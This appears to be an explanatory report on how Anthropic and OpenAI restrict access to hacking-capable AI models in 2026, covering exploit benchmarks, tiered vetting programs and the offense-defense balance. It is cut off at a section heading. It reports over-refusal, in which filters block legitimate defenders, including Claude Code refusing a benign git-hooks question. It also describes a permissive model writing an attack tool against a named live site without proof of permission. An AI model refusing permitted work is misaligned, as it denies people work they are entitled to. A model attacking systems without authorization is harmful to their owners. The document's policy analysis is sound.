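# Access Control over Cyber-Capable Frontier AI and the Strategic Balance in Cybersecurity

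## What restricted-access cyber AI is, and what a strategic balance means

On April 7, 2026, the American AI developer Anthropic announced a language model called Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public. The company had found that the model could discover flaws in widely used software and write code to exploit them better than all but the most skilled human specialists. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published the same day, named eleven partners that would get access, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source code.

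Anthropic had accidentally revealed the model some weeks earlier, in March, by publishing a draft blog post warning of a coming wave of models that would outpace defenders (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). Shares in several security companies then fell by 5% to 11%.

Restricted access means that a provider offers a model, or a less filtered version of it, only to users whom the provider or a government has approved. The firm or government body that decides is the gatekeeper. A gatekeeper that gives defenders more capable tools than everyone else, or gives them the same tools earlier, is practicing differential access. Two months before Anthropic announced Mythos, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) noted that some developers already limited certain products to vetted organizations. Anthropic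 added a frontier model that it withheld from general release mainly because of its hacking ability, and a claim that early access for defenders could improve the security of software everywhere. People have disputed ever since whether a restricted group of users can do that, and whether it can also shift the balance between states. Tests by outsiders are especially important evidence because Anthropic sells the model, chose its users and supplied most of the early facts about it.

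### Flaws, exploits and patches

Suppose a company has sold the same front-door lock to a million households, and the bolt is loose enough to slip back when someone lifts the handle and knocks twice beside the keyhole. The loose bolt is a vulnerability, and the lift and two knocks are an exploit, a working method of using the vulnerability to open the door. Finding the loose bolt and working out how to move it are separate tasks, and a burglar has to do both.

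Until the company learns of the fault, it cannot make a replacement part, and every household is at risk. Security specialists call a software flaw unknown to its maker a zero-day. The replacement part corresponds to a software patch. Many households will take weeks to fit it, and some never will. The time between a fix's release and its installation is called the patch gap. The new part also reveals the fault, since anyone can compare it with the old one and see what has changed. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, make the same point about software, that a patch is a roadmap to the bug. They attribute a large fraction of real-world harm to "N-days", flaws that are public but that only some users have patched.

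The comparison fails in one respect because a burglar has to visit each door, while an attacker can run one software exploit against thousands of machines from another continent with almost no extra effort.

Hacking knowledge is dual use, meaning that defenders and attackers need the same knowledge, just as a locksmith hired to test a company's locks needs to know what a burglar knows. This is why gatekeepers choose among users. A developer could instead train its model to refuse any request that touches on hacking, but Bengio and colleagues warn that overly aggressive refusals hamper defenders. A request to find the weak point in a web server looks the same whether the server's owner or an intruder types it. Gatekeepers can get around this difficulty by approving people and then letting them ask for nearly anything, though they must then judge applicants instead of requests.

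### Why restriction works only on closed models

An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numerical parameters that turn an input into an output. Bengio and colleagues describe a range of access to models, from those that outsiders cannot use at all, through those available in chat applications or through programming interfaces, to those whose weights, code and training data anyone may download.

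A closed model runs on its provider's servers, so the provider can check who is making each request, screen requests and answers with a safeguard classifier (a filter that detects and blocks risky ones), keep records and close accounts. The provider can also withdraw the model from everyone. Anthropic did this with its two most advanced models in June 2026, after a US export-control directive that Woodward and Rogoyski discuss in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

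None of this is possible with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Users can run the model on their own machines, where nobody else sees their requests, and can remove its safeguards by training it further. The developer cannot withdraw the model because other people have saved copies. Restriction therefore applies only to particular models on particular servers, and it keeps a capability scarce only until someone publishes an open-weight model of similar strength, steals the closed one, or builds another and sells it without restrictions. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that open-weight models trail the leading closed models on cyber tasks by a matter of months.

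### What Mythos Preview could do

The evidence on Mythos Preview is much stronger for exploiting flaws than for finding them. Anthropic's staff made the first measurements, reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They took flaws that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in the Firefox browser and had both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview try several hundred times to turn them into working exploits. They also ran their models against roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash each model could cause on a five-step scale, where the top step means the attacker takes over the program's execution.

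*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) added results on two tests led by academic researchers. In both, the model receives a known flaw and has to build an exploit for it. ExploitBench contains 41 old flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome. ExploitGym contains 898 flaws from V8, the Linux kernel and other programs, and gives the model two hours for each.

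| Test | What counts as success | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox (Carlini and colleagues) | A working exploit | 181 successes | Opus 4.6: 2 |
| Open-source projects (Carlini and colleagues) | Full takeover of a fully patched program | 10 programs | Opus 4.6: none |
| ExploitBench (Cheng and colleagues) | Running code of the attacker's choice | 21 of 41 flaws | No other model in the same set-up: none |
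| ExploitGym (Cheng and colleagues) | Unauthorized code execution through the intended flaw | 157 of 898 flaws | Opus 4.6: 15 |

The tests differed in which security protections they left on. The Firefox test left out the browser's process sandbox, an outer layer that contains a break-in, so not all 181 successes would have given an attacker control of a real user's computer. The ExploitGym runs also had security protections switched off. ExploitBench kept its protections on, which makes 21 out of 41 the most impressive figure in the table. Anthropic itself ran the Claude trials for ExploitBench, but the academics who built the test checked the results and transcripts. One competing system managed 2 of the 41, using proprietary tooling around the model.

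*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, tries to put the jump in context by combining about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit-building, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released soon afterward, was about three months ahead (1 to 5). These figures compare each model with past progress. They don't measure lead time, the period between a restricted model reaching a capability and adversaries having a comparable one, because a competitor can also be ahead of the trend.

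To search for flaws, Carlini and colleagues placed a program and its source code in an isolated environment, asked the model in a short paragraph to find a vulnerability, and let it read, run and test the code. Many copies worked in parallel, each on a different file, and a final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and interesting. According to Anthropic, the search found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The thousand runs on OpenBSD that produced this and several dozen other findings cost under $20,000 in total.

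However, a flaw's age is a poor guide to its danger. The OpenBSD flaw was serious because it let an attacker crash a machine remotely, but it did not give the attacker control. The researchers themselves said that another well-known find, a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, would be hard to exploit. Outsiders could check little in April, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic was keeping the details secret. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports so that it could later prove it had held them. It also had contractors review 198 reports by hand, and they agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases.

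Epoch AI acknowledged that the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record across 21 notable organizations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and a surge in spending could have produced much of that rise with older models. The best evidence against a jump in capability comes from curl, a heavily audited piece of networking software whose maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners already. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear and probably lay in fewer false alarms and better ranking of what to fix. Those improvements would still help where human reviewers are the bottleneck.

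A real intrusion requires more than one exploit. AISI built a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", in which an attacker must complete 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so, and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. Neither simulation had human defenders or any penalty for setting off alarms, and in both the attacker started inside the network. AISI therefore concluded from the first round that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but that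 the tests could not show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

Carlini and colleagues report two other observations that matter for any policy of restriction. Engineers at Anthropic with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. Anthropic also had not trained the model specifically for this work; the ability came with general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If that is right, a developer cannot easily leave the skill out of a strong coding model, and every other developer that improves its coding models is moving toward the same ability.

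Mythos Preview has the fullest public record, but it is no longer the state of the art. Epoch AI describes Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, as modestly better than the preview. Anthropic reports in the system card for the next model, Mythos 5.1, that it had the strongest cyber capabilities of any model the company had released by then.

### The offense-defense balance

The offense-defense balance is how the cost and difficulty of attacking compare with those of defending. Many policymakers assume that the balance in cyberspace favors attackers, because a defender has to guard every way in and an attacker needs only one. Rebecca Slayton, who studies science, technology and conflict at Cornell University, disputed this view in a journal article, *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), and in a shorter brief, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017).

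Slayton treats the balance as a matter of net value to each side. Write B for the benefit a side expects from an operation and C for its cost. The comparison is then between

B(offense) − C(offense) and B(defense) − C(defense).

Technology affects the costs of offense and defense but does not fix them. Slayton grants that complex software favors the attacker in principle, because if flaws are scattered at random through a huge system and both sides search for them, the defender is unlikely to find every one first. Organizations can offset this by testing software before they ship it, scanning for weaknesses and installing updates promptly. They also have full access to their own systems, which an intruder lacks. Slayton attributes much of what looks like a natural advantage for offense to attackers' simple goals and defenders' poor management.

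Slayton's main case is Stuxnet, the malicious code with which the United States and Israel sabotaged Iran's nuclear enrichment plant. Breaking into the computers was the smaller part of the job. The attackers also had to learn how the centrifuges behaved, which took expensive and risky human espionage because much of that knowledge existed only in engineers' heads. Slayton estimates that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran and set Iran's nuclear program back by less than three months. But the program mattered so much to both sides that the attack and the defense were each worth the money. Slayton concludes that one can state the balance only for particular operations between particular adversaries, not for cyberspace as a whole.

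Slayton wrote before language models could do any of this work, but the framework helps identify which costs they affect. In the Stuxnet case, skilled labor dominated the costs on both sides: hackers who find and exploit zero-days, administrators who run and defend networks, and engineers who understand the machinery. Mythos Preview makes the hackers' labor much cheaper. Judging by the published tests, it does less for an attacker who needs to know how a centrifuge behaves, or for a hospital that cannot take its systems offline to install an update. A defender who can find flaws cheaply but cannot fix them cheaply gains less than the attacker does.

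Woodward and Rogoyski apply Slayton's argument to frontier AI and conclude that well-resourced defenders may come out ahead while weaker organizations and states fall further behind. Opinion in the wider literature is divided. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favors the attacker and nine that it favors the defender.

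Restricted access is an attempt to lower C(defense) for approved users while leaving C(offense) unchanged for everyone else. But contests between states are more complicated. Slayton stresses that attack and defense require nearly the same skills, so a government with privileged access for its defenders may also have a better tool for its attackers. Anthropic disclosed in April that it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive capabilities with US officials. The Chinese or Russian government may therefore see a policy that helps American companies patch their software as a change in the balance of offensive power.

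### Three meanings of "shaping" the balance

People who say that access control shapes the strategic balance may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one does not establish the others.

The most modest claim is that restriction keeps some attackers from having the capability for some time. An intelligence service with its own experts could write good exploits before 2026, but a criminal group short of skilled people stands to gain far more from a model that does the work overnight. The length of the delay depends on whether it ends when another company matches the model or when such models become widely available. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), Anthropic expected another company to take six to eighteen months to release a model with similar abilities, but GPT-5.5 came close within one month. Its release did not by itself give criminals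 the capability, because GPT-5.5 is also a closed model and OpenAI can screen its users. In late May, Cheng and colleagues still expected another six to twelve months before models at this level became widely available.

A stronger claim is that restriction produces an interim advantage, meaning that attackers do less damage while the lead lasts than they otherwise would have. This depends on maintainers writing fixes and users installing them. If users install no fixes during the lead, attackers are delayed but the systems remain as vulnerable as before. The fixes also help attackers find the flaws. The advantage is hard to measure. Bengio and colleagues note that it is difficult to attribute changes in the number of attacks to AI, and it is harder still to measure attacks that did not happen because a model was restricted.

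The most ambitious claim is that restricting access creates a lasting advantage, meaning that it determines who is stronger even after the other side has comparable models. This could happen in two ways. Old flaws stay fixed once everyone has fixed them, so latecomers would find less to exploit, and a state might use its early lead to build a larger one. But programmers keep writing code with new flaws, and a stronger model may find old flaws that the last one missed. Only a lasting advantage would make access control "decisive" in the strategic sense. A one-year delay that spared hospitals a wave of ransomware would be a considerable public good, but it would not determine who is stronger two years later.

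Anthropic's announcement mixes these claims without distinguishing them. Anthropic concedes that similar capabilities will soon spread, which implies that restriction only delays attackers' access. But it also describes the project as a step toward a "durable advantage" for defenders, and argues that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI. The technical report that Carlini and colleagues published the same day is more careful. They expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, but they base this on the history of fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Attackers could use fuzzers too, and fuzzers still became a standard part of defense. Their forecast is therefore about a world in which both sides have the tools. Restriction has a smaller role, which is to give defenders of the most important systems a head start before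 then.

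## How the access programs work

Researchers proposed differential access as a deliberate policy in 2025, before Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. They argued that developers decided how widely to release a hacking capability based on how people might misuse it, and seldom considered which defenders could use it safely. But refusing everyone is also risky, because attackers may get a similar capability elsewhere, leaving law-abiding defenders with worse tools.

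The proposal gives developers three approaches, from most to least open. Under Promote Access, a developer makes a capability widely available, sometimes as an open-weight model, and offers defenders early access or financial help to encourage them to adopt it. Manage Access limits the capability to users who have passed identity checks like those a bank runs on new customers, and lets the developer control which functions each user gets. Deny by Default reserves the capability for a select few users who are rigorously vetted and continuously monitored. In the most restrictive case, only the developer and governments would have it.

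A developer chooses among these based on both the model and the defenders. The more a model could help an attacker, the closer the developer moves to Deny by Default, and the developer must also consider what other people might build on the model. A defender's claim to access depends on its maturity (its ability to use a powerful tool securely) and its criticality (how much other people depend on it). For a model that could do serious harm, the researchers suggest controlled access for security companies, software suppliers and operators of critical infrastructure, and none for small businesses or the general public.

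Some critical defenders lack mature security teams. A rural water utility, for example, may supply a whole district and have nobody on staff who could tell a working exploit from a broken one. In one of the proposal's example schemes, a trusted operator would use the model to test other organizations' defenses and share the findings with them, without giving them access to the model.

### Project Glasswing

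Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with an approach close to Deny by Default. Anthropic chose the members, although open-source maintainers could apply through another of its programs. The launch partners were Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation, Amazon Web Services, the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and the bank JPMorganChase. Nearly all of them supply software or hardware to many other organizations, so their fixes can protect customers who don't have access to the model.

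Anthropic's promised usage credits were for the preview period. After that, members would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. The full $100 million in credits would pay for at least 5,000 searches as expensive as the OpenBSD one. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source organizations, including the Apache Software Foundation, to help maintainers deal with what the searches found.

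On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to the original 50 or so. It chose them because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). For most of them, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The group included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications, and every new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received the model, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

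In the terms of the 2025 proposal, the 100-million figure measures criticality and the security requirements measure maturity. Counting the people affected is a sensible way to rank suppliers whose code is used very widely. It works less well for a regional hospital, where an attack would affect far fewer people but could kill some of them. Anthropic also made the estimates itself. The company did not consider 200 members enough. It wrote in the same announcement that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, so Glasswing's membership in June was at most about a tenth of one percent of that number.

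### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI chose Manage Access from the start. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals and a limited partnership arrangement for organizations that wanted more permissive models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. In April it added more tiers and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer security requests than the standard GPT-5.4 and can analyze a compiled program without its source code.

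Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's rollout to about 40 organizations a week earlier. OpenAI was trying to spread its tools widely among defenders while keeping attackers out, and Anthropic considered its model too dangerous for that. But no competitor had yet come close to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and the 2025 proposal would recommend tighter limits for the stronger model. The contrast in April therefore doesn't prove that the companies disagreed about how to restrict a model of a given strength.

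*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels of access OpenAI had set up for its newest model by May. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Approved defenders got the same model with fewer refusals, for work such as reviewing code, analyzing malware and checking that a patch works. A separate version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, went to a limited group responsible for critical infrastructure. It was for penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find how an intruder could get in, and for red teaming, a broader exercise in which they imitate a real adversary.

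OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5. It did not intend the model to be much more capable, and did not expect it to score higher on every security test. A user who moved up a level gained permission to do more with roughly the same abilities.

OpenAI illustrated the three levels with two linked requests about a publicly known flaw in common web software. In the first, the user asks for a working exploit with documentation, which a security team might want in order to confirm that its fix works. At the default level, either the safeguards flag the conversation and direct the user to the access program, or the model declines and offers something safer, such as a scanner that reports whether a machine runs the affected version. With Trusted Access, the model writes the exploit and builds a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

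The user then asks the model to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declines and offers to help check systems the user owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber writes a tool for attacking the live site and tests it successfully on the practice server.

In the second request, the user names the site but offers no evidence of permission to attack it. GPT-5.5-Cyber goes ahead because OpenAI has already vetted the user, so much of the protection against misuse comes from that vetting and from monitoring afterward. With Trusted Access, the safeguards still block even approved users' requests to steal passwords, hide inside a network, deploy malware or break into other people's systems.

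Because access depends on who holds the account, OpenAI also tightened its login rules. From June 1, individuals using its most capable and permissive models had to turn on a setting that replaces passwords with passkeys or physical security keys, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*. A passkey works only on the genuine site, which protects users from fake login pages that capture passwords. Organizations could instead attest that their company-wide login resists phishing in the same way.

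In August OpenAI expanded Daybreak, its wider program of security models and tools for defenders, and split it into two tiers, Blue and Red. It also introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, which complies with most requests for authorized vulnerability research, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Days earlier the company had delayed another model, Astra, because it reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

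The newest model in the program is GPT-6 Cyber, introduced on November 5. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents it as a major advance in finding and fixing flaws, and says the company trained it to stay within the scope that researchers set. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (2026) reports that it went first to a small number of approved customers. TrustList's software directory listing, *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), adds that an organization needs Daybreak Red membership and then further approval for this model, and that OpenAI rates its cyber capability Critical, up from High for GPT-5.6-Cyber. The model costs $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens, slightly less than Mythos Preview. OpenAI thus tightened its top level of access as its models grew stronger, while Anthropic widened its own over the same months.

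### Fable and Mythos

When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, it wanted to offer Mythos-level abilities to the public but said it lacked safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to avoid blocking defenders. To Anthropic's knowledge, no other developer had built such safeguards either.

Claude Fable 5, released the same month, avoided the problem by filtering less precisely. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which went to approved organizations. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that Fable 5 went to everyone, with filters that blocked dual-use cyber work. A filter that refuses every request for an exploit does not have to distinguish defenders from attackers. The public could use the model's other abilities, but security professionals without approval could not use the ones they needed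 most.

In April, outsiders could not use Mythos Preview at all. Since the split, they can use the same model as approved defenders, and only the filters keep them from using its hacking skills. The strength of those filters therefore matters much more than it did under Glasswing.

In August Anthropic added another way to use Mythos, similar to the trusted-operator scheme in the 2025 proposal. The company reasoned that a model is riskiest when users can instruct it directly, and much less risky when they receive only a fixed kind of result. Business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code through the Claude Security product. They get a list of flaws, each with a severity rating, a confidence rating and a suggested fix, but they cannot ask Mythos to write an exploit. Anthropic is also working with security companies to put the model inside their products on similar terms.

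This suits organizations that lack experts. In October, Anthropic (2026) extended the approach to open-source projects, which can have its strongest models scan their code regularly for free. It also began sending engineers to operators of power grids, water systems and transport networks. But a list of flaws can help an attacker if the code belongs to a popular open-source library and the person who requested the scan does not intend to report them.

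### The Cyber Verification Program

Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic had been running a simpler program for security professionals who used Opus and Sonnet, its models below Mythos. The safeguards on those models blocked two kinds of request, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or extracting data in bulk, have little or no defensive purpose, and they stayed blocked even for approved users. High-risk dual uses, such as exploiting a flaw or building offensive tools, can be legitimate, and the program unblocked them for approved users. The program had only one level of approval, so a person who analyzed malware got the same access as a team that wrote exploits professionally.

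On October 6, Anthropic merged this scheme with Glasswing and created three tiers, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). All three include Mythos 5.1 and later models but differ in which requests the safeguards allow. The Defense tier covers responding to attacks and checking reported flaws. The Red Team tier adds penetration testing and writing exploits. The Specialized tier has the fewest restrictions and is for authorized attacks on systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfer systems. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the US government jointly vet each Specialized member.

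Existing Glasswing members moved into the Specialized tier without a new review for current models. New applicants must prove that they are authorized to test critical systems and list the work that the Red Team tier would not allow. Running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company, because Anthropic expects Defense access to be enough for most infrastructure operators.

Identity checks are fairly conventional. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) tells individuals to have ready a government photo ID and a phone for a live selfie. Organizations supply a legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications within two days.

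Red Team applicants also have to show a track record. A company's in-house team needs proof of an established security program, such as a current audit certificate or a bug bounty program that has run for at least a year. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand, and show its testers' skill through certifications, public research or a redacted report. A testing firm can qualify with a single strong credential, such as recent credit for discovering a cataloged flaw. Smaller firms without one can apply if they have been in business for a year, employ two certified testers and can document recent work for a client. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but high demand has caused delays.

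These checks are better at confirming who applicants are than what they will do. Anthropic can look up a company in a public register, but it largely relies on the company's word that it has permission for each test and that its staff have passed background checks. A genuine testing firm with one dishonest employee could meet every requirement.

The login rules guard against someone taking over an honest member's account. Many customers connect to the model with an API key, a string of characters that lets a program use their account. Anyone who copies the key can use the account too. Defense members must use multi-factor login and replace their keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key works. From December 15, 2026, they will have to use phishing-resistant login and give up long-lived keys. The higher tiers already require phishing-resistant login, along with company-controlled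 devices and restrictions on outgoing network traffic.

Members also give up some privacy. They must let Anthropic retain their data to look for misuse, and by default its staff may review whatever the automated monitoring flags. Customers who use the models through Google's Agent Platform must turn on data sharing with Anthropic. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes specialists as accepting closer surveillance in exchange for models without the filters.

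Data retention can be a lot to ask of a security team, because its requests may describe unfixed vulnerabilities in its own network. Some organizations are exempt from the retention requirement. For others, Anthropic is preparing a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let eligible customers keep the data in cloud storage that they control. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the system as combining zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse.

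Approval covers only work on a member's own systems and independent research into flaws that the member reports responsibly. A firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate approval for each service. Anthropic accepts services in which the firm's staff operate the model and clients see only the finished, reviewed work. It also accepts some defensive products that hide the model from the customer. It does not yet take applications for products that let customers write their own instructions to the model, because each customer would then have nearly the same access as a member without going through the checks.

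Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) also lists reasons for turning an organization down, including the legal environment it operates in, the risk that someone diverts the capability elsewhere, and the risk that someone compels the organization to hand over its access. Anthropic is more cautious about companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

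Government teams can apply, however. Since November 30, verified US public-sector teams have been able to use Mythos 5.2 through Amazon's GovCloud service, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026). Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

### The programs compared

The table shows each company's levels of restricted access, with OpenAI's as they stood in May and November.

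| Program and level | Who may have it | Work it allows | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Project Glasswing, April to October 2026 | About 200 organizations by June, mostly chosen by Anthropic | Finding and fixing flaws, including penetration testing | Security requirements before access |
| Anthropic: Defense | Organizations and individuals; no default limit on users | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Identity check, multi-factor login, data retention |
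| Anthropic: Red Team | Organizations; up to 75 users | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development | Track record, background checks, controlled devices, data retention |
| Anthropic: Specialized | Organizations; up to 25 users | Authorized attacks on critical systems, research into the most severe techniques | Red Team security rules, malware protection on devices, review with the US government |
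| OpenAI: GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access, May 2026 | Verified individuals and organizations | Code review, malware analysis, exploits for checking fixes | Vetting, phishing-resistant login |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.5-Cyber, May 2026 | A limited group defending critical infrastructure | Authorized penetration testing and red teaming | Stronger verification, account-level controls, misuse monitoring |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber, November 2026 | Selected Daybreak Red organizations | Investigating flaws, reproducing them in test environments, verifying fixes | Further approval, single sign-on, multi-factor login |

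The two companies have ended up with similar arrangements. Both offer a filtered model to the public and a less filtered one to defenders who pass an identity check, and both reserve the most permissive level for organizations they examine individually. Google has no row of its own because its role here is to use and resell Anthropic's models. It was a Glasswing launch partner, and approved customers can access Mythos through its cloud.

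### False refusals and openings for attackers

A stricter filter stops more attackers but also more defenders. Because attackers are rare among a model's users, even a filter that seems accurate can block far more honest requests than malicious ones. Suppose, for illustration, that one in every thousand security requests from the public comes from an attacker, and that a filter catches 95% of those while wrongly blocking 5% of the honest ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it would block 95 of the 100 malicious ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 honest ones, or more than 50 false refusals for each malicious request it stops.

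Axios reported in August that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models. A developer describes a particularly odd case in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (2026). The developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for interesting ways to use new settings for git hooks, small scripts that run automatically when a programmer does something such as saving a change to a project. Claude Code refused on security grounds.

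Other companies have had to explain such refusals to their customers. In documentation reproduced by Tech Dev Notes (2026), the maker of the coding tool Cursor warns that Anthropic's safeguards can limit legitimate security work and that Anthropic, not Cursor, imposes the blocks.

These reports show that over-blocking happens, but not how common it is. Anthropic describes the safeguards on its public models as conservative, says they block most cyber work, and is trying to reduce false alarms in ordinary secure coding. People without approval can still use those models to review code, fix known problems and look for flaws in their own source code, but analyzing malware or confirming that an exploit works may trigger a block.

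Vetting allows a provider to loosen the filter for approved users. If identity checks cut the share of malicious requests in the example from one in a thousand to one in 100,000, the same filter would block about 5,000 honest requests for every attack it prevented, which few security teams would tolerate. But vetting also introduces errors. Anthropic says it expects to mistakenly reject some eligible applicants, and that approved users will still run into blocks on work their tier allows. A small organization that never applies or cannot produce the paperwork remains subject to the public filter, regardless of its intentions.

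The programs distribute these burdens differently. Glasswing gave attackers few accounts to target but shut out almost every defender in the world. Fable gives everyone an account and relies on its filter, so attackers can probe the filter as often as they like and ordinary programmers suffer the false alarms. Trusted Access and the Cyber Verification Program rely more on identity, which gives attackers more reason to steal an approved account. Anthropic's user limits reflect this risk, going from no fixed limit to 75 users and then 25 as the filters loosen from one tier to the next. An organization that exceeds its limit loses the program's permissions in every workspace until it removes the extra users.

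## The case that controlling access can decide the balance

All these checks slow some defenders and shut others out. Supporters of restriction accept this because they think the months before attackers get comparable models are unusually valuable. If defenders use those months to repair widely used software, attackers will find less to exploit when they catch up. A second argument is that a government with sole access to such a model could spy on its rivals and disrupt their systems more easily than they could do the same to it.

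### The window of opportunity

Anthropic's reasoning began with the number of flaws the model could find. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, said that Mythos Preview could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities" that even the best human specialists would struggle to find, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Opus 4.6, Anthropic's latest public model at the time, had found about 500 zero-days in open-source software. Graham's figure is an estimate of what the model could do, not a count of confirmed flaws. But if it is even roughly right, a public release would have let criminals start the same search on the same day as the software's maintainers. Nolan reported that Anthropic feared the model would make large AI-driven attacks more likely in 2026. The company therefore chose to give the defenders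 of critical software what it calls "a head start".

Some outsiders found this persuasive. On the day of the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the industry needed time to prepare.

The US government adopted a similar plan. In *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, Matthew Ferren, a former Defense Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the White House's strategy after Mythos as built around a "window of opportunity". American companies and agencies would use the new models to fix as many flaws as they could before adversaries acquired similar models and used them to attack. Ferren calls the strategy a remarkable about-face for an administration that had been aggressively deregulating AI.

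In May, according to MeriTalk, one US official said that the United States held a strategic advantage because American companies led in frontier AI, while others warned that foreign adversaries would probably get similar capabilities. These views are compatible, because a temporary lead is still worth having if its holder can use it to gain a lasting advantage.

An article in Lawfare argues that restricting access achieves little by itself, and compares it to quarantine during the Covid-19 pandemic. Lockdowns bought time, but developing vaccines, producing them in bulk and distributing them before that time ran out mattered most. In cybersecurity, the equivalent work is deciding which defenders need help first, turning models into tools they can use, and distributing those tools widely.

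The window has also stayed open longer than Ferren's description of it as "fleeting" in June might suggest. On October 21, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* still described the present as a "defender's window" before advanced offensive capabilities became widely available. This could mean that the deadline keeps moving to suit the companies that sell the models. A more favorable explanation is that each stronger model opens a new window, because its developer can again give it to defenders first.

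### Horne's case for moving quickly

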